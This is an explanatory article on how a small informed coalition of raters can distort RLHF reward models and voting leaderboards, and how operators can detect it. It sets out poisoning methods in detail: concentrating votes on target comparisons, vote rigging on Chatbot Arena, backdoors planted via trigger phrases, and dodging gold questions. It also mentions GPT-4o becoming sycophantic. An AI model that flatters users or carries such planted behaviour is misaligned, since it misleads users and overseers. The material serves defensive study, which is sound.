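# Detecting a small informed minority that games the human feedback used to train reward models

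## How preference data train a reward model, and who can distort them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers match what people prefer. People compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model further to produce answers with high scores. Developers use this method because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

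Reward modelling relies on the honesty of the people who compare responses. Training usually pools their judgements without regard to who made them. A small group that knows how the pooling works can cast its votes where they have the most influence, while each member's record looks ordinary on its own. Such an informed minority is harder to catch than careless workers because there is no correct answer to check a preference against, and an unusual vote may reflect either manipulation or unusual taste.

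### Where the judgements come from

In a comparison, the basic unit of preference data, one rater judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user who gives feedback.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the classic paid arrangement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and gave them written instructions. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. Pairs from the same prompt were so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit. The researchers therefore kept each prompt's pairs together in training and divided the loss by the number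 of pairs.

Users supply judgements more cheaply than paid annotators. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody controls the quality of their votes. A company can check paid annotators by slipping questions with known answers into their queues, but it cannot check users this way because they write the prompts.

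Thumbs and hearts each rate a single response, and they are rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot left on about 0.1% of its messages. They raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples, so the few people who press the heart count for far more there than in the traffic. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describes such feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to contain the damage.

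Developers differ in how far they trust these signals. For Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the main reward from trained annotators' comparisons. They gave user signals a supporting role because those stayed noisy even after extensive filtering (*CharacterFlywheel*). In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Nothing in that account points to manipulation, but it shows that users' votes can help change how a widely used model behaves.

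### From votes to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a score r, and the chance that response a beats response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_a - r_b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. To fit the model, an optimiser minimises the sum of -log P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons, searching for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

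Suppose 100 raters compare responses a and b, and 60 choose a. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If five of those 60 raters choose b instead, the gap falls by about half, to ln(55/45), or about 0.20, though a still scores higher.

Real datasets rarely hold a hundred votes on one pair of responses. The reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt, and developers count on it to generalise from sparse data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of generalisation it needs: to new responses, to new prompts and to people who never voted. A distorted vote can therefore shift the scores of answers that no member of the minority ever rated.

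The next stage of training can magnify the shift. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, the tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With an illustrative β of 10, the 60 to 40 split multiplies the odds of a against b by about 58, and the 55 to 45 split by about 7.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the relation just given for the score shows that r equals (1/β) times the logarithm of new probability over old probability, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting one score from another cancels the constant, so the difference can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then adjusts the language model until the formula fits the votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement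 Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still inherits the pooling problem, since it contains no theory of whose preferences should count. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also notes that both DPO and methods with a separate reward model often assume raters have uniform preferences.

### What pooling does to disagreement

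A typical training record holds a prompt, the winning response and the losing one, but not the rater's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this identity "hidden context" because it affects the votes but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Although they all give honest feedback, training on it makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the minority who need it. The operator who collects the data may still have the raters' identities in its logs, and any method that tests individuals or groups needs them.

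Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, with this pooling, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which implies that each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by how often they actually win.

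The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a freely adjustable score for every response. Real training meets none of these conditions, so Borda is better read as an approximation. A response's average depends on which other responses it is compared with, so anyone who can influence the pairings can shift that average without casting a false vote. The opportunity for gaming also depends on how developers combine the votes. Many first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this yields a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests a response wins.

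Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this to RLHF. In an invented example, 51 of 100 raters rank three responses B, A, C, and the other 49 rank them A, B, C. If everyone votes honestly on every pair, B wins 75.5% of its comparisons and A wins 74.5%. If three of A's supporters falsely mark C above B, B's share drops to 74% and A comes first. Everyone still voted honestly on A against B, so an investigator who looked only at that comparison would find nothing wrong.

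### Five kinds of rater

| Rater | What decides the vote | How the record tends to look |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | A judgement of the two responses | Mostly in line with others, with some ordinary disagreement |
| Spammer | The wish to save effort | Close to coin tossing, or a fixed habit such as picking the first response |
| Honest dissenter | A sincere judgement that differs from the majority's | Steady disagreement on certain subjects |
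| Lone strategic rater | The wish to move the trained model towards his or her own preferences | Honest where little is at stake, false where a false vote helps |
| Coalition member | A goal shared with other accounts | Often ordinary alone, with a pattern across accounts |

Disagreement alone is weak evidence of anything. The screened contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Some apparent dissent also reflects no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often make up an answer on the spot, and reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An operator who filters out noise is therefore making a decision with large effects, even if no one is gaming the feedback.

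A standard statistical tool for separating careful raters from spammers is a reliability parameter for each rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model by this parameter. A value of 1 describes a careful rater, 0 a spammer who votes at random, and -1 an adversary who systematically prefers the worse response. The parameter is much less useful for identifying honest dissenters and strategic raters. Both depart from the shared scores on some subjects and follow them on others, so they can end up with the same value. A coalition member who votes honestly on most comparisons, and falsely only on the target comparisons (those that bear on the trait or output the coalition wants to promote or demote), will get a value close to a careful rater's.

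*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategic rater as one who misreports to steer the final model towards their own preferences, and shows that existing methods can reward this. It distinguishes this from adversarial corruption, where researchers assume that someone has tampered with a fraction of the data and do not consider that person's preferences. Strategic raters gain only from false votes that help steer the model their way, so anyone looking for those votes has no reason to expect them to be spread evenly over the record.

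Here, a coalition is a group of accounts that vote towards a shared goal, whether one person runs them or many. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists ways an attacker could acquire such votes: fake accounts, malware on users' devices, and payments to hired annotators. Each takes money or effort, which limits how many votes the attacker controls.

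### What "informed" can mean

Wu and colleagues vary whether the attacker knows the whole dataset or only part of it, and whether the attacker knows the reward model's design. People who rate responses for pay or for fun are more likely to have more limited knowledge.

They may know the pooling rule. The three raters who marked C above B needed to know, or guess, that votes comparing B with C affect how B ranks against A. If the operator had first taken the majority on each pair, their votes would have changed nothing, because B would still have beaten both A and C.

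Even when operators hide the models' names, raters may recognise which model wrote a response from its style, length or formatting. A rater who recognises a favourite can vote for it without weighing the answers. This matters most when the comparisons are between rival companies' models, or between an old version of a model and a new one.

A coalition can also use a running table of published scores to see which contests are close enough for a few votes to matter and to check whether its earlier votes had any effect.

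Finally, raters may choose which items they judge. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can flip votes but cannot change the responses being compared. That assumption fits paid work, where the operator assigns the items. It fits user feedback less well, because users decide what to ask and when to react, so they can concentrate their votes on the subjects they care about.

### Terms for the tests

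A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which describes what the data should look like if nothing unusual is going on. Suppose two models are equally good, so an impartial rater should choose each about half the time, but one rater chooses the first model's response in 16 of 20 comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true, which is about 0.6% for 16 or more out of 20. It is not the probability that the rater is honest, because that also depends on how common gaming is and on whether an honest preference could explain the votes.

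A finding of this sort produces a flag, which is a reason to investigate a rater, group or item but falls well short of proof. A flag on an honest rater is a false positive, and large datasets produce many. If 20 of 10,000 raters belong to a coalition, a test that flags every p-value below 1% will flag about 100 honest raters. Even if it also flags all 20 coalition members, about five flags in six will be wrong.

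Many detectors give each rater a suspicion score and let the operator choose the threshold for flagging. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of gaming raters caught against the share of honest raters flagged as the threshold moves. The area under that curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen gaming rater has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare gaming raters are, so a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still flag mostly honest raters.

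## How few votes can shift the result

To detect gaming, an operator first has to know how small a coalition can be and still change what the reward model learns. A coalition's influence depends much more on its share of the votes relevant to its goal than on its share of all votes.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 raters make 100 comparisons each, or 20,000 in total. Ten of them form a coalition to make the reward model favour a certain trait, such as flattery. In a target comparison, one response has the trait and the other doesn't. The 190 honest raters make two target comparisons each and choose the response with the trait in 40% of them, or 152 out of 380. Coalition members choose the response with the trait in every target comparison and vote honestly on everything else.

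In variant A, the operator assigns items at random, so coalition members also get two target comparisons each. Their 20 votes raise the pooled share of votes for the trait to 172 out of 400, or 43%. In variant B, members have some choice of items and make six target comparisons each, which raises the share to 212 out of 440, or 48%. In variant C, they choose 30 each, which raises it to 452 out of 680, or 66%. The reward model then learns to score the trait higher, although honest raters voted against it by three to two.

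| | Coalition's share of all votes | Coalition's share of target comparisons | Pooled share for the trait | Score difference | Effect on the trait's odds (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters only | 0% | 0% | 40% | -0.41 | ÷ 58 |
| Variant A | 5% | 5% | 43% | -0.28 | ÷ 17 |
| Variant B | 5% | 14% | 48% | -0.07 | ÷ 2 |
| Variant C | 5% | 44% | 66% | +0.68 | × 940 |

The score difference is the Bradley-Terry gap between responses with and without the trait, calculated by treating all the target comparisons as a single contest. The last column applies the idealised formula for the next stage of training, again with an illustrative β of 10. The honest majority remains in Variant B, but the odds that the tuned model shows the trait are about 28 times what they would be without the coalition.

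Coalition votes only add to the trait's side, so k of them raise the score difference by ln(1 + k/152), where 152 is the number of honest votes for the trait. It takes 76 coalition votes, less than 0.4% of the dataset, to tie the contest, and eight per member to tip it. The coalition would need 760 votes to tie if honest raters had made ten times as many target comparisons, but more comparisons on other subjects would not change the number it needs. In a real reward model, votes on one subject can affect scores on another, so the formula would not hold exactly.

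The shift in variant A would be hard to tell from chance. With 380 independent votes, the honest share would typically vary by about 2.5 percentage points from one sample to the next, and the coalition moves the share by only three. Variant B moves it by eight points, but an operator could measure that shift only by knowing what honest raters think, and the coalition's votes are mixed in with theirs. In variant C, each coalition member makes 15 times as many target comparisons as an honest rater, which is much easier to notice.

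### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards for language models give the clearest measurements of how few votes can shift a result, because they publish votes and rank models with the Bradley-Terry formula. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. The simulated attacker could tell with 95% accuracy whether a response came from the target model. It voted for or against that model whenever the model seemed to appear, and otherwise abstained.

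In Huang and colleagues' results, raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Near the bottom, where models have fewer votes, raising the last of 129 models by four places took 381. Most one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes, the figure the paper gives for such a move, but lifting the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236, and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125.

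The 3,127 votes are less than 0.2% of the 1.7 million, but they equal 6.6% of the votes the site already had on the promoted model. For the model at the bottom, 381 votes equal 16% of its existing votes. As in the worked example, both attacks are tiny relative to the whole dataset but substantial relative to the contests they were meant to change.

Because pairs were assigned at random, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast 3,127 useful votes, or about 66 prompts per vote. Random assignment therefore makes concentrating votes more laborious, but it cannot prevent it if users can skip the pairs that don't interest them. Huang and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about $440 on a site with no defences, though Chatbot Arena has always had some.

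An attacker may not need to wait for the target model to appear in a contest, since votes on its rivals can also help it, as in the earlier example with three responses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found in simulation that a few hundred votes could raise a model's rank when the attacker also voted in contests between other models.

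In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models from the same site, which they call LMArena. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the total, raised some models by as many as 20 places and 23 models by more than ten. For many models, strategic votes equal to less than 2% of the total were enough for a rise of two or three places. These results assume that the attacker can identify the models, and the researchers did not test the attack on a live ranking.

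Changes in leaderboard rank can exaggerate the damage. Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to move sat just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores, where a small gain in score moves a model past many others. In a reward model, the score difference matters, so a jump of 20 places on a leaderboard is a poor guide to how much the same votes would distort training.

They also raised models' rankings without adding any false votes, by copying real votes on prompts in a language where the target model did well. Copying votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. As few as 500 extra votes were enough to change rankings. The effect on a reward model might be weaker, since it scores each response to a particular prompt and could learn that Hungarian is a special case. Still, searching for false votes would not detect a coalition that votes sincerely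 but carefully chooses which prompts to vote on.

### Experiments on reward models and preference training

A leaderboard needs only one score per model, but a reward model, or a language model trained directly on preferences, must also generalise from votes to new text. Researchers have measured this separately. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Wang and colleagues flipped selected votes in 2023 so that a reward model preferred longer responses. The language model they trained with it then wrote longer responses.

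Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to control what the replies contained by adding comparisons in which the winning response was positive or negative about a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. Adding 3,500 of these to a dataset of 349,000 made the reward model score the planted text above the response people had originally chosen about 90% of the time, compared with 65% after clean training. In a smaller dataset of 44,000 comparisons, 2,000 additions raised the figure from 22% to 88%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% in both cases, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

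In most of the experiments, one more round of training doubled how often the language model produced the text the attacker wanted. However, the attacker could write the responses as well as judge them, an advantage most raters lack.

Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who could only flip votes. In a safety dataset, with a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, flipping 0.3% of the votes succeeded almost every time. Many of their other tests, which covered simulated control and product recommendations, required flipping 1% to 10%. The attacker could pick the most useful votes to flip from a large pool, but real raters can change only their own, so 0.3% is better read as a favourable case for the attacker than as a typical one.

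The same amount of bad data can have very different effects on different models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The backdoor was meant to make the model mention a chosen name. Averaged over four names, mentions rose by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were not reliably safer. *PoisonBench* used DPO, and according to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor with the same method by using only 0.5% of the data.

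Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked how few votes an attacker needs to flip in principle in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. Their attacker is an annotator who knows the whole dataset and can change votes but not responses. In the simplest case, the reward model computes n fixed features of each response and learns only how much weight to give each one. The fitted weights then depend only on n weighted sums of the votes. When there are far more votes than features, many patterns of votes produce the same sums, and therefore the same reward model. The attacker can choose the pattern that takes the fewest flips.

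Kusaka and colleagues also derive a minimum. Let d_i be the change that the attack makes to the probability of a given vote in comparison i, leaving out any part of the change that has no effect on the fitted weights. In an idealised setting where the attacker can adjust these probabilities directly, the number of flips is at least:

(sum of all d_i²) / (largest |d_i|)

In the worked example, a single feature can record whether a response has the trait. To make the 380 honest votes split evenly, the attacker has to raise the probability of a vote for the trait by 0.1 in every comparison. This requires flipping at least 380 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 38 votes. That is half the 76 votes a coalition would have to add, because each flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

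A reward model with a richer set of features takes more flipped votes to steer, because fewer patterns of votes have the same effect on it. This guarantee weakens when training also adjusts the features. The attacker may then need fewer flipped votes, although success also depends on where training starts and which of several possible solutions it reaches.

### Ratings from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to everyday user feedback. The attacker could write prompts and give the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but could not write the answers. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 10% of which the attacker used to reward the claim that an invented animal called the wag was real.

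The model chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a short general knowledge test stayed at around 60%. In another experiment, which used false financial news, the researchers mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model then chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them.

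The effect was much weaker when the model could answer freely. With 2,000 ratings, it mostly returned to its original answers about wags and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of its free answers contained the planted content. Insecure code was an exception, as the original 10% of hostile ratings led the model to write a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding what it knows.

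The training method also mattered. The main results come from a method that learns directly from single ratings, without a separate reward model. With DPO, the model chose the false claim in 11% of two-option questions and gave it in 5% of free answers. The researchers describe these effects as comparable, but 11% is far below the main result of 51%. The ordinary ratings came from a public dataset, not a live service, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the experiment could not include.

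The study is good evidence that a small group of users could change a model trained on unfiltered ratings, but much weaker evidence that they could make a commercial chatbot repeat any claim they like.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Hillel and colleagues concluded from the news experiment that success depends mainly on the number of hostile ratings and only a little on their share. The strongest support comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

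The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The same pattern held when fine-tuning finished models on example conversations, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

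None of these tests used preference comparisons, and the results for leaderboards suggest the opposite. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size. Manipulating 10% of the votes moved models by about the same number of places at each size, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. Some theory supports this too. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds comparisons to a preference dataset may need a large number of them.

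Both findings can be right if, as in the worked example, a coalition's power depends on how many honest votes it faces in the same contest. Hardly anyone else uses a backdoor's trigger phrase, so almost no clean example contradicts the planted ones, however large the dataset becomes. The fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. The researchers increased the number of harmless instructions a hundredfold, but kept the examples of refusing harmful requests equal in number to the planted ones. Hillel and colleagues likewise suspect that ordinary feedback fails to cancel a planted claim because most of that feedback is about other things. On a leaderboard, by contrast, a larger dataset brings more honest votes on the model that the attacker is trying to promote.

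If this is correct, a large dataset protects popular subjects but does little to protect obscure ones. Suppose only 30 honest raters have judged responses about a minor political party, and they split 12 to 18. Six coalition votes for the losing side would tie the result, however many comparisons the dataset holds on other subjects.

### Attacks on live systems

All of these measurements come from simulations or from models that the researchers trained themselves. They show what a coalition could do, but offer very little evidence of how often anyone has tried. According to a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard as of January 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because it covers one site up to that date and a careful coalition would try to avoid notice.

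There is even less evidence on paid annotation. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers might infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have done less work on how practical this is than on how practical it is to plant text on the public web.

People have reasons to try to shift the result. Fleisig and colleagues note that leaderboard positions affect developers' publicity, funding and eventually revenue. They also point to Kiribati, a Pacific island state that uses the Borda count in some of its elections, where voters had a real stake and knew the voting rule. The political scientist Benjamin Reilly documented that strategic voting and the strategic nomination of extra candidates both worked there.

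## Collecting comparisons so that gaming leaves a trace

An operator can test only what the collection system recorded. In variant C of the worked example, each coalition member made 30 target comparisons and each honest rater made two, but an operator could not see this in a training file without rater identities. The choices operators make before voting starts therefore determine much of what they can detect later, and several of the useful choices cost money or drive away honest raters.

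### Who voted, what they saw and when

The most basic requirement is a persistent identifier, a code that stays with a rater across sessions or projects. It doesn't have to reveal the rater's name. With it, an operator can count how often someone votes on a subject, compare that person with others and, if an investigation confirms gaming, find every vote that person cast. But the operator then holds a record of individual people's opinions, some about politics or health, and has to protect it.

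If the operator does not keep annotator identifiers, nobody can reconstruct them later. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried to compare groups of annotators in four public collections of preference judgements but could not do so for two of them. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, gives combined scores for each response and does not identify the annotators. PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people judge the same item. Most tests for gaming need a record of who made each judgement and how other people judged the same responses, so they cannot run on either dataset.

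The log should also record every comparison shown to a rater, including those the rater skipped. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who voted only when the target model seemed to appear, and who therefore submitted about 66 prompts for every vote. A log of votes alone would contain 3,127 entries and omit the other 203,000 prompts. A log of all interactions would reveal accounts that submit many prompts but almost never vote, and the attacker could not change that ratio by using more accounts. The attacker could hide it by voting on the other pairs too, but that would give the operator many more votes to test.

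Timestamps are easy to record. The system needs two for each comparison, one when the responses appear and one when the vote arrives, because the gap between them measures how long the rater took. Comparing timestamps across accounts can also reveal bursts of votes or votes that follow a public appeal. The operator's server should set the times, since raters control the clocks on their devices.

### Several raters per item, and the same pair twice

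When only one person judges an item, the operator has no other judgement to compare an odd vote with, and so can't tell whether it came from gaming, carelessness or an unusual item. MultiPref, one of the datasets that Jha could use, has four judgements on each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts, and keeps them separate.

Overlap of this kind leaves fewer different items to train on, and a reward model benefits from varied prompts. The 20,000 votes in the worked example could cover 20,000 different items once each or 5,000 items four times each. If the operator spread four votes per item at random over the 200 raters, each rater's 100 votes could be checked against 300 votes from other people on the same items, enough for a rough comparison with the crowd. But any two raters would share only one or two items on average, far too few to tell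 whether they vote alike.

An operator who wants to compare pairs of raters can give everyone a common set of items. If 20 of each rater's 100 comparisons came from a common set of 20 items, every pair of raters would share those items, but a fifth of all votes would go to them.

Another option is to show a rater the same pair twice and see whether the answers match. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend this for paid annotators because it doesn't mistake honest disagreement with an expert for carelessness. Their model supposes that an annotator judges carefully on a share η of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance that the two answers match is then:

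P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2

δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches 95% of the time, one who is careful half the time matches 72.5%, and one who chooses at random matches 50%.

Expert checks need far more data when the comparisons are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked comparisons per annotator to reduce its errors to a reasonable level. A company with the budget for that much expert checking could have the experts do the annotation instead.

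Showing raters the same pair twice exposes careless ones, but it doesn't help against a coalition, because someone who always votes for the flattering response will choose it both times. A spammer who always picks the first response will also look consistent unless the operator swaps the order the second time.

### Questions with known answers

Operators of paid annotation can also mix in comparisons whose answers they already know, often called gold or golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a golden question should have a nearly certain answer and look like the ordinary questions.

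To find candidates, they use an existing reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about, and suggest having human experts check the selection. On most of six public datasets, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They recommend a set of a few tens to a hundred questions.

They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Annotators who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary comparisons than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller when the test questions instead told annotators which option to select, a common check in surveys.

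A company can tie pay to the results of such checks. The simplest scheme pays a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, but annotators who would pass comfortably can then reduce their effort until they only just pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied how much a company loses because it cannot observe effort directly. As the number of checks, n, grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a fixed bonus and to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the score. If these rates hold for small samples, going from 100 checks to 400 divides the loss by about 2.3 with the bonus and by 4 when pay rises with the score.

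Neither scheme is likely to deter a coalition. Both papers model annotators who want to save effort, and *How Humans Help LLMs* contrasts them with annotators who misreport to steer the outcome. A coalition member is willing to make the effort. In variant C, each member votes honestly on 70 of 100 comparisons. If the known-answer questions are among those 70, the member passes as often as any careful rater and collects the bonus.

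A coalition member can pass known-answer questions without recognising them. Good known-answer questions have obvious answers, so the member only has to vote honestly whenever the answer is obvious. The coalition can still vote dishonestly on comparisons where honest opinion is divided.

An operator could write known-answer questions about a suspected target, such as a choice between a flattering response with a plain factual error and a correct one. This would catch members who vote for flattery mechanically, but the operator has to guess the target, and a cautious member will vote correctly on the obvious cases. Treating contested comparisons as if they had known answers would be worse, because the bonus would then penalize honest dissenters. Letting a reward model choose the questions is also risky, because a model trained on gamed votes could assign high confidence to the answer the coalition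 wanted.

Raters who work together can also learn to spot gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions that when the pool of gold questions is small, they recur and workers flag them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a system that let colluding workers share information to detect gold questions. It still worked against various methods of randomising the questions or generating them automatically. Workers who used it spent more time on the questions it identified but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. Those workers had no result to steer, but the finding suggests that an operator with timestamps could look for raters who spend extra time on gold questions.

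Operators cannot use known-answer questions or repeats with ordinary users' feedback, so Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If people in general prefer the stronger model's response 60% of the time, an attentive user should too, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. To catch 80% of random clickers while wrongly flagging 5% of attentive users, an operator would need about 150 votes from each person, which again requires persistent identifiers.

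The simplest form of the method assumes that the stronger model has the same advantage on everyone's questions, so an attentive user whose questions happened to suit the weaker model would look careless. A coalition member who voted honestly on most comparisons would still look attentive.

### Assigning items instead of letting raters choose

All these checks are based on how people vote, whereas random assignment limits which items they can vote on. In the worked example, the same ten people raised the pooled share for the trait from 40% to 66% when they chose their own items, but only to 43% when the operator assigned the items.

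Random assignment also gives later tests a reliable baseline. If 2% of all items are target comparisons, each rater should receive about two in every 100, so a rater who has made 30 in 100 needs an explanation. If raters choose their own items, a rater might make that many just because the subject interests them.

The main drawback of choosing raters at random is that a rater may know little about the medicine or computer code in a response. An operator also has to log the items that raters skip, and may have to limit skipping.

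X's Community Notes, a crowdsourced fact-checking system, shows how an operator can let people choose what to rate and still check the effects of that choice. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Campaigners have tried to exploit contributors' freedom to choose which notes they rate.

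Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached "helpful" status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account it corrected then asked its 160,000 or more Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about 24 hours the note lost that status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least 20 other such appeals by that channel and one other. The timing does not prove that the appeal worked, because a newly visible note also attracts ordinary raters, who may judge it more harshly.

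Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes, describe in *Gaming Consensus* a defence called population sample filtering, which X has added to the system. Contributors can still rate any note they like, but X also solicits ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need attention. The solicited ratings are meant to approximate those of people picked at random to judge each note. The system scores each note twice, once from all the ratings and once from the solicited ratings alone. If the scores differ by more than a set threshold, it does not display the note as helpful.

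The same check would catch variant C. Freely chosen votes favour the trait 66% of the time, while about 43% of solicited votes would. With only 100 solicited votes, that gap is more than four times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation. Variant B is much harder to catch. Its freely chosen votes favour the trait 48% of the time, and even with 400 solicited votes, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

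A solicited sample prevents the coalition from concentrating its votes, but coalition members are still 5% of the raters, which is why the sample gives 43% and not 40%. Refusals can distort the sample further. If honest raters answered a quarter of the requests and coalition members answered all of them, the coalition would cast about 17% of the solicited votes, and the sample would show an even split. The operator therefore needs to record who declined as well as who answered.

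Blocking suits a fact-checking note, which can stay hidden. Someone training a reward model still has to decide what the model should learn about the trait, and the obvious choice is to rely on the solicited votes for that subject. A rule that blocks an item whenever the two scores differ could also give a coalition a new way to suppress items it dislikes, by casting favourable votes for them until the gap triggers the block.

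### What an attack costs

Operators can judge a defence by how much it adds to the attacker's bill. Huang and colleagues and Selvam and colleagues use nearly the same formula:

cost = (accounts needed × cost per account) + (actions × cost per action) + one-off preparation

An action is a vote or, on a site like Chatbot Arena, a prompt that may lead to one.

| Setting | Accounts | Actions | Preparation | Total |
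|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena with no defences | One, about $0 | About $0 | $440 | About $440 |
| One Community Notes item | 10 × $3 = $30 | 10 × $0.05 = $0.50 | About $0 | $30.50 |
| The same item with 1% sampling | 1,000 × $3 = $3,000 | $0.50 | About $0 | About $3,000 |

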